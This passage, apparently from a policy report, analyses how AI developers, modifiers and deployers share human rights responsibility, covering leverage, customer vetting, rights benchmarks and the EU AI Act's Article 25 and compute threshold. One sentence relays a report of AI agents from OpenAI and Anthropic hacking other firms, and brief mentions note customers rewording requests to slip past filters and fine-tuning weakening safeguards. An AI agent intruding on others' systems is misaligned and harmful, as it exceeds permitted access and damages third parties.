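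Wood also claimed that the Guiding Principles already include a modest version of his view, because they call for action by companies that are only linked to a harm. Since such companies did not contribute to the harm, he reasoned, their responsibility must come from their ability to influence others.

This inference is doubtful. If leverage created the responsibility, a linked company with no leverage would have no responsibility to act. Yet the United Nations expects such a company to try to gain leverage, and to consider ending the relationship if it cannot. The link seems to create the responsibility, while leverage determines what the company can do about it. Wood might answer that a company able to build leverage already has some ability to help. He also accepts that connections are the main basis for responsibility in his own account, so his view is closer to Ruggie's than the titles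 and slogans suggest.

Wood and Ruggie still disagree about harm that has nothing to do with a company's product. For example, a landlord might use a model only to write advertisements and personally turn away tenants because of their ethnicity. The Guiding Principles do not require the model's developer to act. Wood thinks a close enough relationship with the wrongdoer is enough to create a responsibility, so the developer might have to speak up if the landlord were a major partner, though probably not if the landlord were one small account among thousands. He would also require companies to use their leverage to do good, which Ruggie left voluntary.

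The dispute matters less when the harm comes from the use of AI. The model is then part of how the harm happens, so the developer is linked to the harm under the Guiding Principles and connected to it on Wood's account. On both views the developer should use its leverage, and the practical question is how much it has.

### How the form of access affects leverage

With hosted access, the developer usually takes part in every use of the model, so it can act at any time and choose how far to go. Besides filters and usage limits, the OECD's list of measures includes prepared safe answers to particular questions, the removal of features, and bans on certain uses. If the insurer ignored its warnings, the developer could stop the model from assessing disability claims but still let the insurer use it to translate letters.

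The strongest measure is to suspend the service, temporarily or permanently. The OECD advises companies to have a process for deciding whether to restore a suspended system, including extensive testing and ideally some outside involvement. It recommends a high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of harm.

Even hosted access does not give the developer full control. A customer can spread its requests over several accounts, word them so that a filter misses them, or move to a competitor. If a cloud company runs the service, that company may hold the controls, and the developer may have to persuade it to use them. Filters can also do harm. BSR gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to explain why a racial slur is offensive because the question contains the slur.

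In a private installation, the developer's leverage consists mainly of the contract and whatever the customer still needs from the developer. The OECD suggests that after a sale, companies consider restricting essential services such as customer support, updates and the running of servers. This would quickly affect a hospital that relies on the developer to fix faults, but might have little effect on a government agency with its own engineers and a stable system.

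Withholding updates can also hurt the wrong people. If an update corrects a bias against older patients, a hospital that does not receive it will keep treating them unfairly. A developer would do better to withhold new features and keep sending safety fixes. It can also increase its leverage before installation, for example with a contract that lets it inspect how the customer uses the model and requires the customer to delete its copy if the contract ends.

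The developer of an open-weight model has most of its leverage before release. It can decide which capabilities to include, whether to publish a smaller model instead, and what the licence forbids. The OECD recommends that companies consider releasing systems gradually as evidence about their risks comes in. A developer could offer hosted access for some months, study how people misuse the model, and then decide whether to publish the parameters. Once it publishes them, it has to rely on the licence, which is hard to enforce.

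The developer has some influence over people who want its latest model, because it can train the next version differently or attach stricter terms to it. This doesn't affect users who are content with the old copy, and a police force that has already built a working surveillance tool may well be among them. The developer keeps ordinary commercial leverage over companies that also buy hosting or technical support from it.

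For open-weight models, Wood's condition of ability makes more sense if it refers to the time before release, when the developer could still have withheld or changed the model. Otherwise, on his view, a developer could avoid responsibility by giving up control.

### Control points and joint leverage

Customers can have leverage over developers too. A bank that spends millions on a model can insist on seeing the results of bias tests. A school that pays a small monthly subscription probably cannot, and it lacks the staff and access to examine every company behind its software.

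The OECD proposes concentrating on "control points", places in a supply chain that offer particular visibility or leverage, or where a product changes form. These are usually a few companies that deal directly or indirectly with many others, and that regulators and auditors already examine or soon will. The OECD thinks some large companies in AI may have many of these features, and gives chip manufacturers, foundation models and very large online platforms as examples.

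A company can check whether the control point carries out proper due diligence. If it does, the company can be somewhat reassured that it need not examine every other company in detail. It can include an expectation of due diligence in its supplier contracts, share information through a confidential system, or join an industry-wide scheme.

The approach can save a lot of duplicated work, but it gives only limited assurance. A check on the developer might show that it tested its model for bias against women, but not whether a particular employer had set up its recruitment tool to reject people who live far from the office. Much of the harm in AI arises from this kind of configuration, which the developer may never see. There is also an imbalance of power, because a company that many others must go through has leverage over all of them, while each of them alone has very little over it.

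Organisations with little leverage of their own can gain some by acting together. Wood describes a case where customers in a bar watched a rape and did nothing. He argues that each had a duty to try to get the others to act, even if none of them could have stopped the attacker alone. Similarly, a hundred schools could jointly demand that a developer stop training its model on pupils' conversations. The OECD encourages companies to cooperate through industry associations, with other interested groups and with governments. It recommends shared initiatives to smaller companies in particular because they can pool the costs.

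For example, an investor group called the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI has since 2022 approached 44 technology companies that had no public AI principles when a 2021 benchmark assessed 150 companies. The OECD reports that this pressure helped get 14 more companies to announce principles, bringing the total to 47 of the 150. Joint pressure can apparently get companies to respond. But publishing principles takes little effort, some of the 14 might have done so anyway, and the figures do not measure whether anyone was treated better as a result.

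Competitors who act together must also obey competition law, which exists partly to stop companies from agreeing how to treat their customers. According to the OECD's guidelines for multinationals, credible initiatives on responsible conduct will not typically break it. The AI guidance advises companies that have doubts to ask the competition authority, to be open about what they are doing, and to cover joint initiatives in their existing compliance programmes. Being open reduces suspicion, but it does not make an anticompetitive agreement lawful.

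AI developers could probably safely share a method for testing whether a model discriminates against tenants. An agreement among all the main developers to refuse the same customer would be far riskier, although it might be the only way to make the customer change. A developer acting alone can often lawfully turn the customer away, but the customer may then go to another developer.

### When leaving is not possible

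The OECD treats disengagement, or ending a business relationship because of harm, as a last resort. A company may consider it when attempts to reduce the harm have failed or are not feasible, or when the harm is severe enough. If there is a realistic prospect of improvement, staying is often preferable, because a company that leaves gives up its leverage and the harm may continue with a less careful supplier. Temporary suspension can be a useful middle course, since it gives the other side a reason to improve and the relationship can resume if they do.

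Before ending a business relationship, a company should also consider the people who depend on it. A hospital's billing department might misuse a model that also sorts urgent messages for the doctors. If the developer cut off the hospital overnight, patients could suffer. The OECD wants companies to consult the people affected and plan how they will leave. In this case, the developer could end the billing service at once and give the hospital time to replace the other services.

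Developers can usually find other customers, but a customer may find it much harder to replace a developer. AI is becoming part of ordinary business software, and only a handful of companies develop general-purpose models or make the chips that run them. The OECD acknowledges that disengagement "might not be possible" in some cases and says its consequences in AI need more research.

If a company cannot leave a business relationship, the OECD recommends that it report the problem internally, keep monitoring the relationship, and reconsider the decision when circumstances change. The company may also benefit from explaining publicly why it is staying and what it is doing to reduce the harm.

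The OECD's admission is realistic, but companies could use it as an excuse. Many deployers could switch to another developer or run an open-weight model themselves. Switching costs money, because they would have to test the new model and adapt their software to it, but an expensive alternative can still be a reasonable one. The admission is more convincing when every major developer causes the same harm, such as by training on personal data without proper consent, because switching would then change nothing. It also applies to a small company whose office software contains a model it did not choose and cannot remove.

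Even a deployer that cannot leave its supplier can often stop using AI for a particular purpose. A town council may be unable to avoid AI in its email program, but it can stop using AI to decide who receives housing benefit. A council that says it has no choice of supplier should still have to explain why it needs the model for that decision.

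## What should a model developer do about its customers' uses?

A developer cannot inspect everything its customers do with its model, but it can identify the uses most likely to do serious harm, test for them, choose its customers with some care, and act on what it learns later. This work starts during the model's design and continues for as long as people use the model. European law requires part of it, mainly giving information to companies that build on the model.

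### Before release

The developer needs a list of foreseeable uses and misuses. It can begin with the uses it plans to advertise, then add what customers did with its earlier models and the harms people have reported from competitors' products. For each use, it should ask who could get hurt and how badly.

The developer can use the list to decide what to test. If it expects property companies among its customers, it could write several hundred rental applications, change only the applicants' names, and compare the model's scores. To test for misuse, it could pay people to try to make the model write threats to debtors. A fault found at this stage is much cheaper to correct than one that has spread into hundreds of products.

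BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) lists ways developers add to the risk of harm before release, including weak safeguards, incomplete or overconfident testing, and poor release decisions. It also warns against building too many general safeguards into the model, because content that is harmful in one setting may be acceptable in another. A model that refused to discuss violence would be little use to a charity that supports abused women. The developer should therefore block the few uses that are harmful almost everywhere, such as making sexual images of children, and give customers the information they need to manage the rest.

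The developer should also consider the test results when deciding how to release the model, since the form of access determines how much leverage it keeps over its customers. If a model is very good at identifying people from photographs, the developer could offer only hosted access, or screen the companies that want a copy.

### Customers and sales

Companies commonly check new customers against sanctions lists. BSR wants them to also examine the customer's human rights record, conditions in the country where the product will be used, and how the customer or others with access might use it. For example, an immigration agency on no sanctions list may still want a model to decide whom to detain.

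Sales staff are often the first to hear what a customer wants, so the developer should tell them which sales to flag. Warning signs might include a customer that sells to police forces, plans to make decisions about individuals' income or housing, asks for the removal of a safeguard, or will not explain its purpose. Someone outside the sales team should then decide whether to approve the sale, because a salesperson on commission has a reason to overlook problems. The developer could also approve some uses and refuse others, for example by letting the immigration agency use the model to translate letters but not to recommend detentions.

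A use policy sets out what customers may not do and what they must do first if their use is risky. A specific policy is more helpful than a general one. A software company learns more from a rule that it must test for bias before scoring tenants, and have a person review rejections, than from "Do not discriminate." BSR recommends that developers also publish guidance on building safe products and consider making compliance with it a condition of the contract. Meta published such a guide for its Llama models. The contract should require customers that resell access to pass on the same terms.

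### Setting priorities among thousands of customers

A developer with thousands of customers has to decide which uses to examine first. How severe a harm would be and whether it could be repaired are better guides than the number of people affected, because they vary much more from use to use. BSR notes that generative AI products almost always reach a great many people.

It therefore makes sense to sort customers by sector and use. Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation, argued for this approach in a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, whose members work on technology, privacy and free expression. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) reports that policing and immigration enforcement stood out on this basis, because the most autonomous uses there tend to target the people least able to resist.

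Suppose a developer has 10,000 customers, 100 of whom use its model in seriously harmful ways, and it can review 200 customers a year. Reviewing 200 at random would find about two of the harmful ones. If 80 of the 100 are among 500 customers in high-risk sectors, reviewing 200 chosen at random from those 500 would find about 32.

Sorting customers by sector would miss some harmful ones. In this invented example, twenty are outside the high-risk sectors and would never be reviewed. The developer therefore still needs automated checks and a complaints channel that cover all customers, and it should review a few customers from the lower-risk sectors each year. It should also not start with its largest accounts just because they bring in the most revenue, since a small company that sells software to prisons may pose a far greater risk.

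### After release

When the developer hosts the model, it can search for signs of the harms on its list, such as a customer sending thousands of messages that threaten arrest. If the model runs on the customer's own computers, the developer usually has to rely on the contract, for example by requiring the customer to report serious incidents.

A complaints channel can reveal harms that no filter would detect. It should be open to everyone, because the people hurt by a use of AI are often not the developer's customers and may not know who made the model. BSR therefore recommends a single point of contact to coordinate remedies when several companies are involved, so that they can't send the injured person from one to another. The company the person already deals with seems the natural choice, provided it passes complaints about the model to the developer.

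When a complaint or an automated check points to harm, the developer can ask for an explanation, restrict a feature, or suspend the account. The customer should be able to challenge the decision, since the developer may have misread the evidence. If the likely harm is severe, the developer should suspend the account first and hear the challenge afterwards. It should then add the case to its list of foreseeable misuses and test the next model for it.

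### What the AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has imposed four main duties on providers of general-purpose models, a group that includes most of the developers discussed here. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build AI systems on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data.

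The information for other companies has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex sets the minimum content:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system that can include it;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the release date and methods of distribution;
- the model's architecture, its size, and the inputs and outputs it handles;
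- the technical means needed to build the model into a system;
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing.

The annex does not mention the results of bias tests. To get them, a company building a tenant-screening tool would have to argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without them. The duty also covers only companies that build systems, so a landlord who uses the finished product has no claim to the information under Article 53, and neither does a rejected tenant. Developers are exempt from this duty if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters and basic technical details, unless the model is one of the most advanced, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

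The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. It provides a standard documentation form, and signatories agree to answer requests from those building on their models, normally within 14 days. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Code's relationship to the Act is not entirely settled. The EU Ombudswoman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission for more clarity after a member of the European Parliament pointed to possible discrepancies between the two (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

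The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and require a developer to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market, but it says it prefers to hold technical discussions with developers first (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

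The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

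A company that builds on a model can now complain to the European Commission if the developer withholds information. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), complainants must identify themselves and give reasons, but their complaints are treated as confidential. A small software company may still hesitate to complain about a developer whose model its whole product depends on.

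### What developers do in practice

BSR based its assessment on published material, interviews across the industry and with outside experts, and two years of its own confidential assessments of generative AI products. This gave it an unusually close view of company practice, although Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are among its members. It found that developers often know little about the products built on their models and may lack expertise in the fields where customers use them. Customers may know their field but lack the skills or money to fix a fault. BSR concludes that developers and customers have to exchange information, and that this is harder when they have no direct relationship.

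BSR also observed that few human rights assessments of AI had been published in full, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer examined and addressed a risk or never looked for it.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. The review found that staff are more aware of the risks, and that companies have made work on them more routine and use more toolkits and guidelines. But staff often lack training and support from their organisations, and the tools often do not fit the product or industry. Efforts to involve users and other outsiders also run into difficulties.

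The poor fit matters most for developers of general-purpose models, because their customers work in many industries. However, the review's evidence is limited. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, only nine included anyone from Asia, and just two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show that a company has adopted a checklist, but rarely whether fewer people were harmed as a result.

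### Testing models against human rights standards

Researchers have begun to turn human rights standards into tests that a developer could run. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) propose a three-stage method in which the tester chooses a realistic task where a model could affect people's rights, designs measurements of the possible harm, and interprets the results in terms of particular rights.

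The researchers tried the method on news headlines. During a 2024 presidential debate, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers had five models write headlines for articles from 14 news organisations of varying political leanings, using 12 wordings of the request, and checked whether each headline corrected the claim.

Overall, 53.3% of the headlines said clearly that the claim was false, 28.2% cast doubt on it less directly, and 18.5% did not correct it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the claim uncorrected least often (13.8%) and Llama 4 Maverick most often (24.8%). But when Claude left it uncorrected, it mentioned ethnicity in 72.8% of cases, the highest rate of the five models, which a single score would not have shown.

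The figures are approximate because the researchers sorted the headlines by keywords, which matched human judgement about 79% of the time. Some "uncorrected" headlines also look harmless. One published example is about a mayor's remarks on a growing Haitian population and doesn't mention pets.

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of rights in *UDHRBench*. They wrote 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and put them to four chatbots. Two of the researchers judged whether each answer was consistent with the Declaration.

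| Chatbot | Consistent | Partly consistent | Inconsistent | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 73.1% | 15.5% | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| Fanar 2 | 50.3% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.8% | 15.5% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.4% | about 12.5% | 42.1% | 0% |

The chatbots rarely rejected a right openly. More often, they used efficiency or public safety to justify an objectionable conclusion. For example, ChatGPT would have let a state accept a death row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments because the prisoner had consented. A filter that looks for insults or threats would miss an answer like this.

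The percentages don't measure how often these chatbots violate rights. Raad and colleagues describe their work as a stress test, and they chose difficult questions that left the chatbots little room for evasion. The two judges had also written the questions, and some of their verdicts are debatable. For example, they marked chatbots down for supporting the detention of someone who had made credible public death threats. The Declaration prohibits arbitrary detention, but many lawyers would not call this detention arbitrary if a court had approved it.

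Using AI to judge does not remove the problem. When Raad and colleagues had the models classify the partly consistent answers as simply consistent or inconsistent, ChatGPT classified 62.3% of them as inconsistent, while Fanar classified 90.8% as consistent. Models also have trouble with human rights law itself. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading models scored about 50 to 57% on legal reasoning in a pilot test on the right to water. A developer should not let a model decide whether a customer is violating someone's rights.

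Even a perfect test of a model could not show whether it does harm in a particular setting. If a model leaves a false claim uncorrected in 18.5% of its headlines, a website that publishes them automatically will publish all of those errors, while a newspaper whose editors catch nine in ten will publish errors in about 2% of the headlines. Raman and colleagues left the possibility of repair out of their measurements because it depends on the organisation using the model. A model that passed every test can also do harm if a customer gives it unfair instructions.

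Such tests are still useful for comparing versions of a model and deciding where to look more closely. If a developer publishes its method along with its results, customers can repeat the test with their own data and instructions.

### Agents

The case for continuing due diligence after release is especially strong for agents, which are AI systems that act for a user, for example by searching files, sending messages or making purchases. Yang's December 2026 account of the Global Network Initiative discussion gives several reasons why a single assessment is not enough.

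An agent changes after release as it accumulates memory and is given new tools and tasks. A landlord might first use an agent to arrange viewings, then connect it to social media and ask it to recommend tenants. The developer's tests of how well it arranges viewings would not show whether it recommends tenants fairly.

Agents can also combine details that seem harmless separately. Yang cites research in which language models inferred people's location, income and sex from anonymised Reddit profiles with up to 85% accuracy. An applicant who agreed to a credit check has not agreed to such inferences and may never find out about them. Yang also reports that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law concluded that companies should repeat their due diligence for as long as a system is in use.

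Yang's article does not measure harm, but its main argument requires little evidence beyond the fact that agents change. A sensible developer would repeat its assessment whenever it gives an agent a new kind of tool or a longer memory, when customers start using the agent in a high-risk sector, and after any serious incident. The developer also needs customers to report what they have connected to the agent, because it often cannot see these connections.

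### Does monitoring customers invade their privacy?

Monitoring can itself cause harm. People put medical records, legal problems and confidential business plans into AI systems, and a developer that reads them all would create a store of secrets that employees could misuse, hackers could steal and governments could demand. Journalists and activists have particular reason to fear this. BSR points out that other rights, such as free expression, depend on privacy.

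When rights conflict, BSR recommends limiting each as little as possible. A restriction must serve a legitimate purpose, be necessary and proportionate to that purpose, and not discriminate. Under this test, a developer could search messages automatically for specific severe harms, provided that a person read only the flagged messages and the developer kept them only for a short time. It could not read messages out of general curiosity or monitor a religious charity more closely because of its members' faith.

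The developer can often learn enough without reading messages. It can ask a recruitment company for its bias test results, check request volumes, or follow up on complaints. A hospital could monitor its own use and report incidents. Privacy is therefore a good reason to avoid indiscriminate monitoring, but a weak reason to do nothing about a customer that several people have credibly accused of abuse.

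### Can developers foresee what customers will do?

BSR accepts much of this objection, because a developer may not know of any particular use when it trains the model.

A developer can carry out due diligence without predicting every product, however. It can foresee that someone will use a general model to screen job applicants, without knowing which company, and can test the model for bias. BSR considers it certain that some people will try to misuse generative AI. Many of the harms are also well documented, such as those from apps that make nude images of real people, so a developer that releases an image model without any protection against this use has little basis for calling it unforeseeable.

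How much a developer can foresee also depends on its own choices. One that asks customers about their plans and reads complaints will know far more than one that does neither, and carelessness should not give a developer a better excuse. The objection is strongest when a use is truly new, or when someone adapts an open-weight model without telling the developer. In those cases the developer is not at fault for failing to predict the harm, but it should still respond once it learns of it.

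## When does responsibility pass to a company that modifies a model?

Under the due diligence standards, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for what its changes do, but the developer remains responsible for the faults it built in, because the standards judge each company by its own conduct. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, can move the legal role of provider, along with most of the duties, from one company to another. When this happens depends on whether the company has changed a general-purpose model or a finished product.

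### What fine-tuning changes

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, arrange the ways of adapting a model from light to heavy. At the light end, a company writes standing instructions for the model or connects it to documents in which it can look up answers, without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing the training on new examples. Some fine-tuning methods train only a small number of added parameters, so even a small firm can afford them.

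The developer's tests measured how the original model behaved. Suppose they found that it scored rental applications equally whatever the applicant's name. Once a software company has trained the model further on a landlord's past decisions, the company is no longer using the model that was tested, and the new one may have learned the landlord's prejudices. Further training can also change behaviour well beyond the subject of the new examples. Hacker and Holweg point to research in which even a little fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour unexpectedly. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

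They therefore want two rounds of testing. The developer tests the original model under standard conditions, and the modifier tests the adapted one in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the original, the companies can also give both versions the same input. If only the modified version produces the harm, the modification is the likely cause.

This comparison is useful but can mislead. The original may have a mild bias that the landlord's data makes much worse, in which case both companies contributed to the result. Harm can also come from an adaptation that doesn't change the parameters. In one of Hacker and Holweg's scenarios, a model relies on an outdated maintenance manual and puts workers in danger. The company that chose the manual is the obvious one to hold responsible.

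### Families of modified models

Modification is common, and developers often modify models that others have already modified. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish and download models. They built family trees linking each fine-tuned model to the model it was made from, and found that the families vary widely in size and structure.

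As models are repeatedly modified, their documentation tends to get shorter and more often consists of templates or automatically generated text. Licences also change, usually to more permissive terms and often in breach of the parent model's licence. A developer's ban on a dangerous use may therefore have disappeared by the time a third or fourth company downloads a modified version of the model.

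A short description can be adequate, and many models on the site are probably experiments that never affect anyone. But a company that picks a model several modifications removed from the original can't assume that anyone passed on the original warnings.

### Article 25: three ways to become the provider

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and credit. A system is a model together with the interface and other parts that make it usable. The provider must manage risks, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and check that the system meets the Act's requirements (a conformity assessment). For most of these uses, the duties apply from December 2027.

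Article 25 sets out who takes over these duties. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, another company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

1. **It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.** A recruitment agency might sell a software company's ranking tool as its own. The two companies can divide the duties differently by contract.
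2. **It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.** A modification is substantial if the first conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.
3. **It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.** This includes general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, illustrates the second event with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the same is true if the retailer only retrains the tool on the last twelve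 months of applications, or lowers the score needed for the shortlist through a settings page that the seller supplied, though either change could lead to someone missing out on a job.

Whether responsibility passes depends heavily on the seller's first assessment. A seller that planned for yearly retraining and covered it in that assessment remains the provider after the retraining. If the assessment was narrower, the same retraining could make the retailer the provider. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice for sellers, and wants routine updates to stay outside the rule so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a lenient rule. But Schnurr also sensibly suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have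 added up to a substantial one.

The third event requires no technical change to the model. A company that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for filtering CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg go further and argue that an HR department makes its company a provider if it uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates, even if a person checks the result. Schnurr finds the line less clear when HR staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. The stricter reading protects applicants better on paper, but it would give a ten-person firm a software manufacturer's duties for trying a chatbot on a few candidates, and firms of that size might ignore those duties.

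### What the first provider still owes

The original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. According to the European Commission page, amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 specify that this help can include, where relevant, technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing.

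None of this applies if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance on classification also treats a system as high-risk itself if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A clear exclusion in its documents could therefore spare a developer both the high-risk duties and the duty to help anyone who ignores the exclusion. The exclusion would count for much less under the UN and OECD standards if the developer knew that hundreds of recruiters were using its chatbot to reject people.

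Another part of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. The July amendments added suppliers of AI models to this rule. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. It is hard to see how the developer of an open-weight model could sign an agreement with every company that downloads it. Schnurr also finds it unclear whether a ban on high-risk uses releases a supplier from this duty.

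The Act also does not appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about the modification. The original provider may therefore lose its legal role for a system, and the chance to warn the new provider, without finding out.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act has no equivalent rule for a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model. The European Commission tried to fill this gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under them, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

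The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed during training, as an indication of such a change. The modifier counts as a provider if its modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission (2025) chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed limit would have included minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones.

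If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is one third of that, or 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^21 operations uses one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it does not become a provider of the model.

If a modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) when the original is a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations on the model in the example would not be a provider if it knew the original figure, but would be one if it could neither find nor estimate it, so a developer that withholds the figure could create duties for its customers.

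A company that modifies a model beyond the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added, and its copyright policy need cover only that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the company takes on all the safety duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

The one-third rule appears to still be in place in December 2026. According to Cooley, the July amendments left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same fraction. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has said its approach may change as the technology develops. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that reviewing compute thresholds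 was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Raising the threshold of 10^25 would change the cutoff only for modifiers who don't know how much compute was used to train the original model.

### What the rule leaves uncovered

The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the compute threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Compute measures how much work a modifier did, but the harm depends largely on what the model learned from the new data. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes an advanced model on hate speech. A hateful chatbot is not a high-risk system under the Act, so Article 25 does not apply. If the fine-tuning used little compute, the organisation is not a provider of the model either, so nobody has to assess the modified model, even though the developer assessed the original.

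The tenant-screening company could likewise fine-tune a model on years of biased rental decisions without becoming a provider under either rule. Hacker and Holweg do not count housing among the Act's high-risk uses, although a tool that also judged applicants' creditworthiness might qualify. The company might still have to pay damages under discrimination or product liability law.

Gradual changes can also fall below the threshold. If five companies in turn each used a fifth of the original compute to modify a model, none would reach the threshold, although the last version might have little in common with the first. Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and others use its score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarms. A planned update makes the first system more accurate, but the others now receive scores that their makers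 never tested them with. Patients may be less safe as a result, even though no company has substantially modified a system.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A company that modified a model would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the review found major risks. A company that fine-tuned a model on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass the review, but one that used badly biased data would not.

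Their test fits human rights due diligence better because it takes account of how bad the harm could be. However, the modifier carries out the review itself and has a reason to find nothing, and the legal basis is an analogy with Article 25 that a court might reject. The Commission's one-third threshold is much easier to check. It is only an indication of a significant change, so the Commission could in principle treat a smaller modification as significant. The Commission has not done so, and its FAQ describes provider status as exceptional and ties it to the one-third threshold.

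### What can a small modifier be expected to do?

The UN and OECD standards apply to a company that modifies a model, no matter how little compute it uses. But the OECD does not intend its practical examples as a checklist and accepts that some will not suit every situation.

A five-person company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to score rental applications does not need a human rights department. It could keep a copy of the original model, record where its new data came from, and test both versions for bias against particular names. It could also ask a tenants' organisation which other groups landlords tend to reject, and give its customers a short account of what it did and did not test.

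Several such companies could follow the OECD's advice to pool costs by paying for one set of test applications and each running it on its own model. Each would still have to interpret its own results, because nobody can learn about one company's fine-tuning from another's. Hacker and Holweg propose joint testing by developers and modifiers, a database of models and their modifications, and simpler compliance for small firms that leaves their liability intact. The July amendments went some way in this direction. Cooley notes that they let somewhat larger firms use the simpler documentation available to small ones.

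A small company can reasonably be asked for less paperwork, but its size is a weak reason to skip the most important tests, because five people can sell a product that scores 100,000 tenants. If they cannot afford to test it for discrimination, they could instead sell a tool that sorts applicants' documents without scoring the applicants.

Small companies that modify models can object that they are being asked to take responsibility for a model they did not make and cannot examine. They rarely know what data the developer used or which problems it found and left unfixed. The Act's information duties help only partly, because most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, and a public summary of the training data will not show why a model gives lower scores to people with a particular surname.

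A company can do much of its due diligence without knowing how the developer trained the model. It can measure how the model treats applicants, and it knows what data it added itself. It can also choose a better-documented model. If it finds a fault it cannot correct, it can decline to sell the product for the affected use.

The objection is much stronger for faults that ordinary testing would miss. A model might reveal someone's medical history only in response to an unusual question, and a small company has no practical way to search for every such case. If the company took reasonable care and its changes did not make the fault worse, it is probably only linked to the harm. The developer chose the training data and had the means to check it, so it is more likely to have contributed. The modifier should still report the fault to the developer and warn its customers, some of whom may have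 modified the model again.

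## What must the organisation that deploys an AI system do?

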